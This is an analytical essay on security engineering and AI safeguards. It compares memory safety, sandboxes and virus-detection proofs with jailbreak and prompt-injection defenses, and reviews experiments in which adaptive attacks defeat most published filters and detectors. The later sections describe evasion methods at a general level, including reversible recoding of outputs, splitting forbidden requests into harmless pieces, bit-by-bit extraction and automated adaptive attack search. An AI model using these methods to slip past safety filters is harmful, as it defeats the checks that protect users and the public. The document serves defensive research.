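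*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) reviewed this history and concluded from real exploits that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. The magazine version, *Eternal War in Memory* (2014), mentions that in 2013 hackers exploited memory flaws in the latest releases of Chrome, Internet Explorer and Firefox.

Attackers still exploit memory-safety flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. MITRE, a US non-profit that classifies software flaws, ranked the types of weakness behind a recent year's entries in its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*. Use-after-free flaws ranked second and writes outside a buffer ranked third.

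Mitigations can still make exploitation harder. An attacker who once needed only an overlong input may now also need a flaw that reveals addresses and a carefully assembled chain of code fragments. The number of attacks this prevented is much harder to estimate. *WarGames in memory* (2013) reports that memory corruption attacks were at an all-time high, but its graph uses CVE data, which count reported flaws, not attacks. Since mitigations leave the flaws in place, that count could rise even if fewer attackers managed to exploit them.

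Canaries also slow programs down. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine* measured a slowdown of about 2% to 3% when the compiler added them to every function. Szekeres and colleagues found that developers adopt only protections that don't slow programs down too much, and Burow observes that very few of the mitigations researchers have proposed ever came into use.

Whether a defense counts as structural can depend on how broadly one describes the attack. Non-executable memory is a structural defense against running injected code, but only a mitigation against taking over a program through a memory flaw. Similarly, a developer might make it impossible to jailbreak a model by hiding a request in a particular encoding, but users could still get the same help by wording the request differently. Safety fine-tuning also resembles a mitigation more than a memory-safe language, because it can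 leave the model's harmful knowledge in place and make it harder to get at.

### The browser sandbox

Sandbox designers assume that attackers will sometimes take over a program despite other defenses, so they limit what the program can do. A web browser, for example, constantly opens files from strangers. If the whole browser had the same rights as its user, a flaw in its image decoder could let a malicious page read the user's documents.

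Browsers such as Chrome divide their work between processes with different rights. A renderer process decodes images and runs the page's scripts, but the operating system doesn't let it open the user's files. To save a download, the renderer has to send a request to a separate browser process, which has the necessary rights and can deny the request. This design follows the principle of least privilege, as does a login page that can read passwords but not change them.

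The attacker with the image flaw now controls only the renderer. He may be able to read what is on the page, but to reach the user's documents he needs another flaw in the browser process or the operating system. At a hacking contest Google held in 2012, a contestant called Pinkie Pie chained six flaws to escape Chrome's sandbox. This is good evidence that an escape took a lot of work, though a contest can't show how often criminals managed one.

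Sandbox escapes still occur. In March 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-2783, a flaw in Chrome for Windows that attackers had already used to escape the sandbox. Kaspersky, which discovered the attacks, concluded that the attackers had first used another exploit to run code in the browser, which Kaspersky could not obtain.

Sandboxes and memory-safe languages strengthen each other. Vander Stoep argues that a high density of flaws undermines otherwise solid designs, because attackers can chain the flaws together. Suppose an attacker has a working renderer exploit on 10% of days and a sandbox escape on 10% of days. If these are independent, the attacker has both on 1% of days. Halving each figure would cut this to 0.25%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because real attackers can keep one exploit until they have the other.

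A sandbox can keep a jailbroken model from deleting files or sending emails, but it is less useful when the harm lies in what the model tells its user. If a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, the model can do harm just by answering, and the sandbox can't block all answers because a chatbot has to be able to reply to its users.

### SQL injection twenty years after the remedy

Parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's input separate from the database command, are among the cleanest structural defenses. SQL injection still ranks second in MITRE's annual list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. The list was published in December 2025, the same month David C described SQL injection as rare in websites. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the number of CVE records for SQL injection rose by almost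 1,000 in a year.

David C and MITRE are measuring different things, so MITRE's ranking doesn't show that he is wrong. MITRE ranks a weakness by how many CVE records it accounts for and how severe they are on average. Those records mostly describe flaws in products that many people can install, including obscure ones. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, for example, includes a record for SQL injection in a photo-gallery add-on, which only an attacker who already has high privileges can exploit. A flaw in a website that a company wrote for itself will usually get no record.

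The number of records also depends on how people report and classify flaws. MITRE says that the total number of CVE records grew, that fewer records in the US government's database had weakness labels in 2024, and that it changed how it counts. An increase of 1,000 records therefore doesn't show that developers made the mistake more often.

Evidence about exploitation fits David C's statement better. MITRE's list links only four SQL injection flaws to known exploitation, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection. In that related flaw, a program passes a visitor's input to the operating system as part of a command. SQL injection is also not among MITRE's top ten weaknesses for known exploitation. These counts and rankings may partly reflect what defenders notice, since MITRE warns that some kinds of exploitation are hard to detect.

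The most relevant figures come from OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on tests of over 2.8 million applications and counts how many have a given weakness at least once. It describes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact" and ranks the wider category of injection fifth, down from third. The data mostly cover weaknesses that automated tests can find, but these tests look for injection more than for most other weaknesses.

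David C is therefore probably right about how common SQL injection is in websites, but the attacks through a single file-transfer product showed that it can still do harm.

### Why adoption took so long

David C says SQL injection attacks on websites peaked around 2010. If so, they probably kept increasing for about six years after MySQL introduced prepared statements, which few websites had adopted.

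Other old mistakes have lasted too. A CISA review published in August 2026 attributed 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities to "stubborn weaknesses", which have been on MITRE's annual list nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security reports that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met MITRE's 2007 definition of "unforgivable", which covered well-documented mistakes that are trivial to exploit. CISA blames the culture of software companies, not a lack of technical solutions. But Help Net Security objects that the review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges to build safer software have achieved less than they promised.

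Developers had practical reasons to hold back from using memory-safe languages. In 2013, *WarGames in memory* listed too much overhead, garbage-collection pauses, poor support for existing code, greater complexity and no direct memory access. Rust removes some of these obstacles because it has no garbage collector and gives programmers low-level control. Google has also funded work on combining Rust with older code, including through a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation.

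Google now says that Rust saves its developers time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers undo medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size. He compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, although teams may still have chosen Rust for easier tasks. If he is even roughly right, companies have a reason besides security to adopt Rust.

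Canaries spread with much less effort from programmers, because a compiler can add them to existing code. Operating systems can likewise turn on address randomisation and non-executable memory for everyone, and *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) notes that current Linux distributions do so by default. These defenses are weaker than memory safety, but they have probably protected far more old C programs than rewriting them has.

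The provider of a hosted model can deploy a new defense more easily than the average software company, because it can change the model for all of its users at once. If somebody invented a structural defense against jailbreaks that didn't make models much less useful, these providers could adopt it quickly. The developer of an open-weight model could build the same defense into its next release, but people who had already downloaded the old version could keep using that.

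## What proofs say about detecting viruses and harmful text

A bounds check stops an overlong input without working out whether the sender is an attacker. A malware detector, however, has to tell malicious programs from harmless ones, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no detector can do this without mistakes. Researchers have since tried to prove similar limits for filters that look for harmful text. If such proofs apply to the filters that providers use, they would be a strong reason to work on structural defenses instead.

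### A program with the detector built in

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, counted a program as a virus if it infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a vendor claims to have a perfect detector, D. Given the code of any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen's counterexample contains D:

`if D(this program) = "not a virus" then infect another program, else stop`

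If D answers "virus", the program stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so no detector can be perfect, even with faster computers or better algorithms.

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) claimed more broadly that defending against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. But he also pointed out in his 1984 text that a defender can detect any particular virus. If D passes the program above and the program starts infecting others, the vendor can add its code to a list. An attacker can then write a new virus that evades the improved detector, and the cycle can continue without end, as in the contest between HELLO and HELLA. Cohen expected viruses and defenses to coexist in some kind of balance, and he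 suggested that defenders might accept some false alarms and missed viruses to catch a large number.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans derives the same result from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes any program P, redirects its changes to temporary files so that it can't infect anything, and attaches an infection routine to the end. The combined program is a virus only if P eventually stops, because otherwise it never reaches the routine. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

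This version makes it clearer that detection is hard because a programmer can put any puzzle in front of the harmful step, and the detector then has to solve it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds an exception. Certifying this short program as safe would prove the conjecture, which no mathematician has done.

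Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost everything programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can always tell correctly which ones do. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it is still easy to check whether a program's code contains the bytes for HELLO.

### Four answers and a reversible recoding

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of argument to language models. They use "censorship" for any method by which a provider restricts a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set. Syntactic censorship restricts text based on its form, such as whether it contains a slur from a list, while semantic censorship restricts text based on its meaning, such as whether it explains how to do something illegal. Safeguard classifiers mostly attempt semantic censorship.

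Their first argument uses Rice's theorem directly. A provider may want to block malware that a model writes, but no filter can always tell from a program's code what it will do. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Their second argument is meant to hold even when inputs and outputs have a maximum length.

The proof relies on an assumption called the invariance of semantic censorship, which holds that if a text is impermissible, so is any reversible recoding of it, provided that the recipient knows how to reverse it. For example, somebody with the key can still read and use encrypted instructions for tax fraud. The proof also assumes that the model can follow an instruction to recode its answer.

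Suppose a model has only four possible answers, which it writes as two digits. `00` explains how to commit tax fraud, `01` is a soup recipe, `10` is a poem and `11` is a weather report. The provider wants to block only `00`. A user can ask the model to flip one or both digits of its answer, and can recover the original by flipping them back.

| Digits the user asks the model to flip | What the tax-fraud answer becomes | What it looks like |
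| --- | --- | --- |
| None | `00` | Tax fraud |
| Second | `01` | Soup recipe |
| First | `10` | Poem |
| Both | `11` | Weather report |

A filter with access only to the output `01` can't distinguish a soup recipe from a disguised answer about tax fraud. Under the invariance assumption it has to block the disguised answer, and therefore `01`. The same reasoning applies to `10` and `11`, so the provider's only consistent policies are to forbid all four answers or none.

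Theorem 2 in the paper proves that, for any finite set of outputs, either all are permissible or none are. If only some were permissible, there would be a reversible recoding that turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. A user might know how to reverse that recoding, so the permitted text would have to be forbidden too, which is a contradiction.

The proof is valid, but it sets a very demanding standard by requiring the filter to treat every recoding a user might know as if the user were using it. Nearly everyone who receives a soup recipe wants to make soup, so a provider will rarely be wrong to let one through.

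The filter in the theorem also sees only the output. If it could read the request to flip the second digit, it could flip the digit back and check the result. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Theorem 2 does not cover filters that examine inputs and outputs together, but argue that an input may contain a complicated program for recoding the answer, and that Rice's theorem applies again to predicting what such a program does.

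Longer texts cause another difficulty for the attacker. To make a page about tax fraud come out as one particular soup recipe, he would generally have to know the page already, in which case he wouldn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues expect real attackers to use a general method, such as a cipher, that doesn't require this knowledge. The output of an ordinary cipher looks like gibberish, which a provider could block, though this would also block some people with honest reasons for using encoded text.

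Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a perfect filter exists whenever outputs have a maximum length. They explain that this doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the two results define forbidden text differently. They assume a fixed list of forbidden strings, so whether `01` is forbidden doesn't depend on who reads it, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues it depends on what the reader can decode. A filter that is perfect by the first definition can therefore still give a user the disguised tax-fraud answer.

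### Harmless answers that add up

Glukhov and colleagues' other main argument, about what they call Mosaic Prompts, also applies to syntactic filters. A user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine the answers into something harmful. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Many of its functions, such as file encryption, also appear in legitimate programs, so a filter that examines one answer at a time may find nothing wrong.

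Even if the provider permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user could still extract a forbidden text. Computers store text as ones and zeros, so the user could ask for it one digit at a time, with "yes" standing for one and "no" for zero. The filter would have to permit only a single answer to rule this out completely.

This would be slow. At eight digits per character, a 2,000-character page would take 16,000 requests, and the model would have to work from exactly the same hidden page each time. Combining larger pieces is more practical, but the user then has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet does not help a user who must already know the forbidden text to put the letters in order. Mosaic Prompts are therefore most useful to people who already have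 considerable expertise.

Glukhov and colleagues say that computer security often deals with "unsolvable" problems, and they still recommend standard defenses such as access control and user monitoring. Their access-control scheme assigns security levels to users, models, tools and files. A tool may carry out an instruction only if it comes from a source at the same level or a higher one. This limits what an untrusted user or document can make the system do, however the instruction is worded.

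They also describe a very strict syntactic filter that lets the model choose only from a list of approved templates, such as one for reporting that a named sender has asked for a meeting. The provider can check every template in advance. But if both inputs and outputs must follow templates, the provider might as well replace the model with a lookup table, which would be much less useful than an unrestricted model.

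Like a sandbox, access control does little against a user who only wants an answer in text. User monitoring is more relevant to jailbreaks. A provider that looks at all of a user's requests together could notice 16,000 yes-or-no questions, and perhaps even requests for the components of ransomware. It couldn't if the user spread the requests across several providers.

### Filters weaker than the model they protect

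Disguised text need not look strange, so blocking gibberish won't always stop recoding. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there could be a model that responds harmfully to certain other prompts. No filter much faster than the model could tell those prompts apart from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that there are puzzles nobody can solve in less than a set amount of time, which is a common assumption in cryptography.

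Cohen showed that every detector makes a mistake on some program, even with unlimited time. Ball and colleagues consider filters with limited time, which is more realistic, but they prove only that some model exists for which all such filters fail. They concede that the model they construct for the proof is contrived, but argue that flaws that looked contrived have later caused real damage. Their example is the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

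The theorem about prompts also requires the filter to be weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that anyone with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. In practice, providers also want filters to use little compute. But a provider could use a small filter for most requests and a much larger one for those that look suspicious, although this doesn't help with a harmful prompt that looks innocent to the small filter.

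Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. This goes further than the theorem, which doesn't show that every existing model has prompts of this kind. The article also describes a practical attack, inspired by the theory, that got past the filters on several commercial models in 2025. The difference in power between filter and model was therefore a real weakness in those systems, though it may not be one in every system.

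Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about filters that read a model's answers. For any model, there could be another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. But the standard of harm is also an artificial construction, and they note that output filters are easy to build wherever harm is easy to recognize. Their harder cases include a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain customers be excluded. Plain instructions for making a weapon should be easier to recognize, since the user has to be able to follow them.

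They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence therefore can't be separated from its judgment. Even if they are right, their conclusion doesn't rule out safeguard classifiers that read the model's internal states. Glukhov and colleagues also leave these classifiers out of their analysis, though they doubt that anyone could guarantee that such classifiers are reliable.

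### How much a worst case matters

Cohen proved that a virus detector must make at least one mistake, but his theorem doesn't determine how often mistakes occur. Antivirus software can still be useful, and decades later, products block nearly all the malware in some tests.

It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so one could in principle run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state and so would repeat forever. Evans shows that this is impractical, because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

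A time limit makes the problem more manageable. If the system stops every program after an hour, a checker can find out whether a program does anything forbidden by running it in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both always right and much faster than this. A program could run a faster checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted, like Cohen's virus.

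He also tested how often such difficulties arise by chance. Of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Running each program for eight steps caught all the unsafe ones among the shortest programs but missed about 30% among the longest. Running them for 128 steps or more missed none, excluding programs whose behaviour he could not determine. But when he generated programs to defeat seven fast checkers, each checker was wrong every time about the program built to defeat it. He concludes that the problem is "adversarial rather than typical".

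Few people write programs at random, so we can't infer anything about real software from the 1.6% figure. The contrast still shows that a checker can be nearly perfect on ordinary cases and useless against an attack designed for it. But the programs in the test contained the checkers they were meant to defeat, and users of a hosted model can't normally build the provider's classifier into an attack.

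Amer and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically. Their main theorem concerns a model that could produce any text of any length. A filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can always decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can, any filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

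Infinitely many texts can make up only a tiny share of what a model actually writes. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted text less often than that rate. They don't show how to find such a filter, but because one exists, the theorem sets no minimum for the average error.

A low average error isn't enough if attackers choose the inputs, however. Suppose one request in a million comes from an attacker, he gets a forbidden answer half the time, and each such answer does at least $10 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least

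`1/1,000,000 × 1/2 × $10,000,000 = $5`

per request, even if the filter never makes a mistake with anyone else. This calculation also holds for policies that an algorithm could enforce perfectly. What matters is how often attackers succeed, which somebody has to measure.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) combines theoretical arguments with measurements of how often filtered models produce harmful outputs. Across several models and types of filter, more computing power reduced the estimated rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. This suggests that adding computing power to the same filters has diminishing returns. The results can't show that a different kind of filter would level off at the same rate, or how much harm the remaining outputs would do.

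The proofs rule out any guarantee that a filter alone, on a powerful general model, will block all harmful text and nothing else. They are a much weaker reason to abandon filters, because most security measures come without such a guarantee.

### Harm without a definition

Memory safety shows why these proofs are no bigger a problem for structural defenses, even though those defenses offer guarantees. By Rice's theorem, no tool can correctly decide for every C program whether it will ever write outside its buffers, because that is a question about the program's behaviour. Memory-safe languages can still prevent such writes because their designers found two ways to avoid answering the question.

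One option is to reject anything doubtful. Rust's compiler does this, so it also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle similarly describes the checker for add-on programs in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, as admitting only what it can prove safe. Programmers have to rewrite a rejected program in a form that the tool accepts.

The other is to wait until the program tries to do the forbidden thing, as a bounds check does. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if somebody has specified the forbidden actions and the monitor can detect and stop each one. They also prove that the difficulty returns if the forbidden act is delivering a certain kind of text. The monitor then has to classify the text before letting it through, which is the original filtering problem.

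Both methods depend on an exact definition of what is forbidden. Memory safety has one, which is roughly that a program may use only memory it has allocated and not yet freed. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Writing a ninth byte into an eight-byte buffer is an error whether the input came from an attacker or a customer with a long name, and no legitimate user needs the program to do it.

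"Harmful help" has no comparable definition. A locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock and get the same answer. A description of a software flaw can help one reader fix it and another exploit it. Because the text is identical in both cases, no rule based only on the text can permit it in one case and forbid it in the other, however much computing power is available. This limit does not depend on the undecidability results of Turing, Rice and Cohen.

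Virus researchers had a milder version of this problem. Cohen noticed that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus under his definition, so a behavioural detector would need to know which uses of a system are legitimate. Evans's example is a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which may be malware, an ad blocker the owner wants, or something the owner knowingly accepts in return for another benefit. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a detector that watches for bad behaviour and disrupts it couldn't be perfect, but says the challenge is to define that behaviour precisely enough. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and co-author of Ball and colleagues' paper, told Quanta Magazine that she doesn't know what aligning AI with human values means, "since human values seem to be a moving target".

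A detector can tolerate a vague definition better than a structural defense. Its developers can train it on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, accept that it will get borderline cases wrong, and retrain it when they change their minds. A structural defense builds a definition into the system and enforces it in every case, so if the definition is wrong, the defense will consistently prevent the wrong thing.

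Rejecting everything doubtful also does more harm with language models than with programming languages. A programmer can usually rewrite a rejected Rust program so that it does the same job, but a nurse who needs to know the lethal dose of a drug can't ask for a different fact. Amer and colleagues add that refusals can themselves be dangerous, because a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs, though they don't claim that any particular filter has done so.

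Harmlessness is harder to preserve than memory safety when pieces are combined. If two pieces of Rust code follow the ownership rules and neither uses `unsafe`, joining them can't create a buffer overflow. But two harmless answers may add up to a harmful one, as Mosaic Prompts show, so a service could be harmful even if every answer met a perfect definition of harmless.

Designers can avoid part of the problem with a narrower rule. A provider could forbid instructions for making nerve agents no matter who asks, because so few people have a good reason to get them from a chatbot. It could also answer some questions only for verified users, such as the staff of a known laboratory. This replaces a judgment about purpose with an identity check, which computer security has long used. But the provider still has to decide how much chemistry counts as instructions, and a verified user can still have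 bad intentions.

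## Experiments on defenses built from known attacks

An imperfect filter may still stop most attacks, including new ones. To find out whether a jailbreak defense can stop new attacks or only known ones, as a signature does, researchers have to test it on attacks that differ from those its developers had seen. Image recognition researchers have run such experiments for more than a decade, and most of the defenses they tested failed.

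### Thousands of papers on misread images

Image-recognition software computes scores from the brightness of each pixel. Suppose a toy version looks at only two pixels and calls the image a cat if this number is above zero:

`3 × (first pixel) − 2 × (second pixel)`

An image with pixel brightnesses 0.50 and 0.70 scores 3 × 0.50 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.1, so the software labels it a cat. If an attacker darkens the first pixel by 0.05 and brightens the second by 0.05, the score becomes 3 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.15, and the software no longer labels it a cat. Anyone who knows the weights 3 and −2 can work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel. Real images have thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

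Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many defenses against such attacks, described the results in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In one example, a leading model recognized a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then classified an almost identical picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. The mathematics used to train a model also finds the small changes that fool it, so testing a defense should be easy. Yet researchers kept publishing defenses that didn't work. One appeared at a top security conference with an accuracy of 92% on ordinary images. Carlini changed one character in the paper's own test code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

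He also looked at the best papers, since every field has weak ones. On a standard collection of small images, the best defenses improved steadily until 2020 and then hardly at all in the four years before his talk, even though the field had produced over 9,000 papers.

Training a model on a fixed set of altered images doesn't protect it for long, but some developers have had partial success by generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout its training. This is like an antivirus vendor writing new viruses to beat each version of its scanner before releasing that version. The method has made models more robust, but only to the kind of change used in training.

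Carlini expected language models to be harder to defend because there is no formula for whether a text explains how to build a bomb, whereas everyone agrees on which pictures show cats. He could find out in two days whether an image defense worked, and he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model. But he conceded that an attacker can vary far fewer dimensions in text than in an image, which might make defense easier. He also thought that image researchers might have made their problem too hard by giving the attacker complete access to the model.

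### Twelve defenses and attackers who knew them

In October 2025 Carlini and 13 co-authors, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the largest test of this kind on language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses from four families:

- Three add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimized against earlier jailbreaks.
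- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used static tests, which run a fixed collection of old attacks against the defense. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks. Their automated attackers revised their attempts based on how the defended system responded, and over 500 people attacked the defenses in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

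Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Attackers succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. They could redirect a model protected by Data Sentinel about as well as an unprotected one. The results for MELON give some idea of how much secrecy helped. On one model, attackers who knew nothing about the defense succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

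Eight of the defenses faced the same benchmark, AgentDojo, in which a model carries out office tasks while reading text that an attacker may have planted. MetaSecAlign is a model in its own right, but the team combined the other seven with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those results can be compared fairly closely:

| Defense | User tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success |
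| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

On this model, Spotlighting barely helped even against old attacks. The 1% figure seems to come from combining it with MetaSecAlign, which already resisted most of those attacks. PIGuard did best, probably partly because it blocks so much, but with it the model completed only about half as many of its users' tasks.

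The attack's success also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with no added defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The team believes a larger budget would have raised those rates, but did not test this.

### What the success rates leave out

A success rate of 100% here means that the attacker eventually found a working attack for each test case, not that every attempt worked. The search program had up to 800 tries per case and typically needed 46 when it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard. In the human contest, fewer than 10% of submissions succeeded against most combinations of model and defense. A provider that can recognize failed attacks might notice an account that makes dozens of them in a row.

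Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers generous conditions. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their search program also received each detector's confidence score, which a real service need not reveal. These conditions are reasonable for testing whether a defense is sound, but they tend to overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

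The team warns that its rates aren't generally comparable across defenses, since it followed each developer's own test procedure. It tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten defenses against prompt injection. Both jailbreak defenses failed almost completely. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites separate work that also reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, by changing the numbers inside the model that represent the text. But two defenses are a small sample, and neither result shows how much harm the answers could have done.

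The selection also excluded designs such as CaMeL, which determine what a model will do before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about defenses that depend on a model recognizing or resisting an attack, but almost none about structural defenses.

### Detectors that read the model's internal states

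Some newer detectors classify prompts using the numbers a model computes while processing them. An attacker can easily reword a request, but changing how the model represents the request's meaning should be harder. Much of the research on these detectors concerns jailbreaks, so it also fills part of the gap left by Nasr and colleagues.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier detectors of this kind against attackers with full access to the model and the detector. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the jailbreaks. The team's own detector, MTK, compares a prompt with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts at each layer of the model. In their adaptive tests, MTK caught 76% of jailbreaks on one model and 85% on another.

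MTK did much worse when other researchers tested it on old attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK and three other internal-state detectors on 12 published families of jailbreaks, without adapting the attacks. They set each detector to flag about 1% of harmless prompts from real users. Averaged over the 12 families, MTK caught between 12% and 37% of the attacks across four models, and no detector caught more than 42% on any model.

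Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure success. Developers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is then 0.94, but if the detector can flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, its threshold has to be above every attack's score, so it catches none. MTK came close to this on one model, where its AUROC for one attack family was 0.94 but it caught only 11% of those attacks, even with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

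The false alarm rate also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on curated prompts, it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users.

Their most informative experiment changed MTK's stored examples. On Meta's Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of one attack family. The team replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts of the same shape as that family, none of which were in the test set, and MTK then caught all of the family's test prompts. A signature list also catches a new attack once the vendor adds an entry for it, but a list that gains an entry for HELLA still catches HELLO. MTK's average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, another model, the same change reduced detection even of the targeted family, and cut the average for the others from 47% to less than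 10%.

These experiments used detectors from research papers and open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, some of them years old. They didn't include the constitution-trained classifiers that protect some hosted models. Tehabsim and colleagues also counted attack prompts, not harmful answers, so some of the attacks that MTK missed may not have worked.

### Copying old attacks and learning from them

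A defense is signature-like if it protects only against inputs that closely resemble the examples it was built from. To find out whether it is, researchers have to test it on inputs that resemble those examples to different degrees. Breaking the defense doesn't prove that it was a signature, since attackers also got past stack canaries, which contain no description of any attack.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether PIGuard, a learned classifier, had merely memorized its training data. That data included 53 of the 62 attack texts in one collection, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 texts inside the records that a customer-service program returns, PIGuard caught 52% of those in its training data and 56% of the others. A list of blocked phrases, which matches text literally, would have done far better on the familiar ones.

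However, PIGuard had learned something almost as narrow, apparently what the documents in its training set looked like. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark whose inputs were in its training data, but 2% of those on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues saw it stop all the static attacks on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they didn't hold it to 1% false alarms. Liu found that at its default setting it flagged 30% of harmless outputs, including a message that read "Password updated."

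Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best in Liu's tests, had no training data in common with any of the benchmarks. It caught 82% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 100% on a second benchmark for agents (models that use tools), but only 38% on BIPIA. Its developers had trained it on inputs resembling those an agent reads. A learned detector can recognize attacks it has never seen if they appear in documents like those it was trained on. Liu used only static attacks and treats all these detection rates as upper bounds.

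Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested for the same problem by withholding data. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. In the usual test, which mixes all the datasets and sets some examples aside, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time, this fell to 0.912. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can do well in the usual test by recognizing which dataset an example came from. The classifier still did far better than guessing, which would give 0.5, so it had also learned something about attacks.

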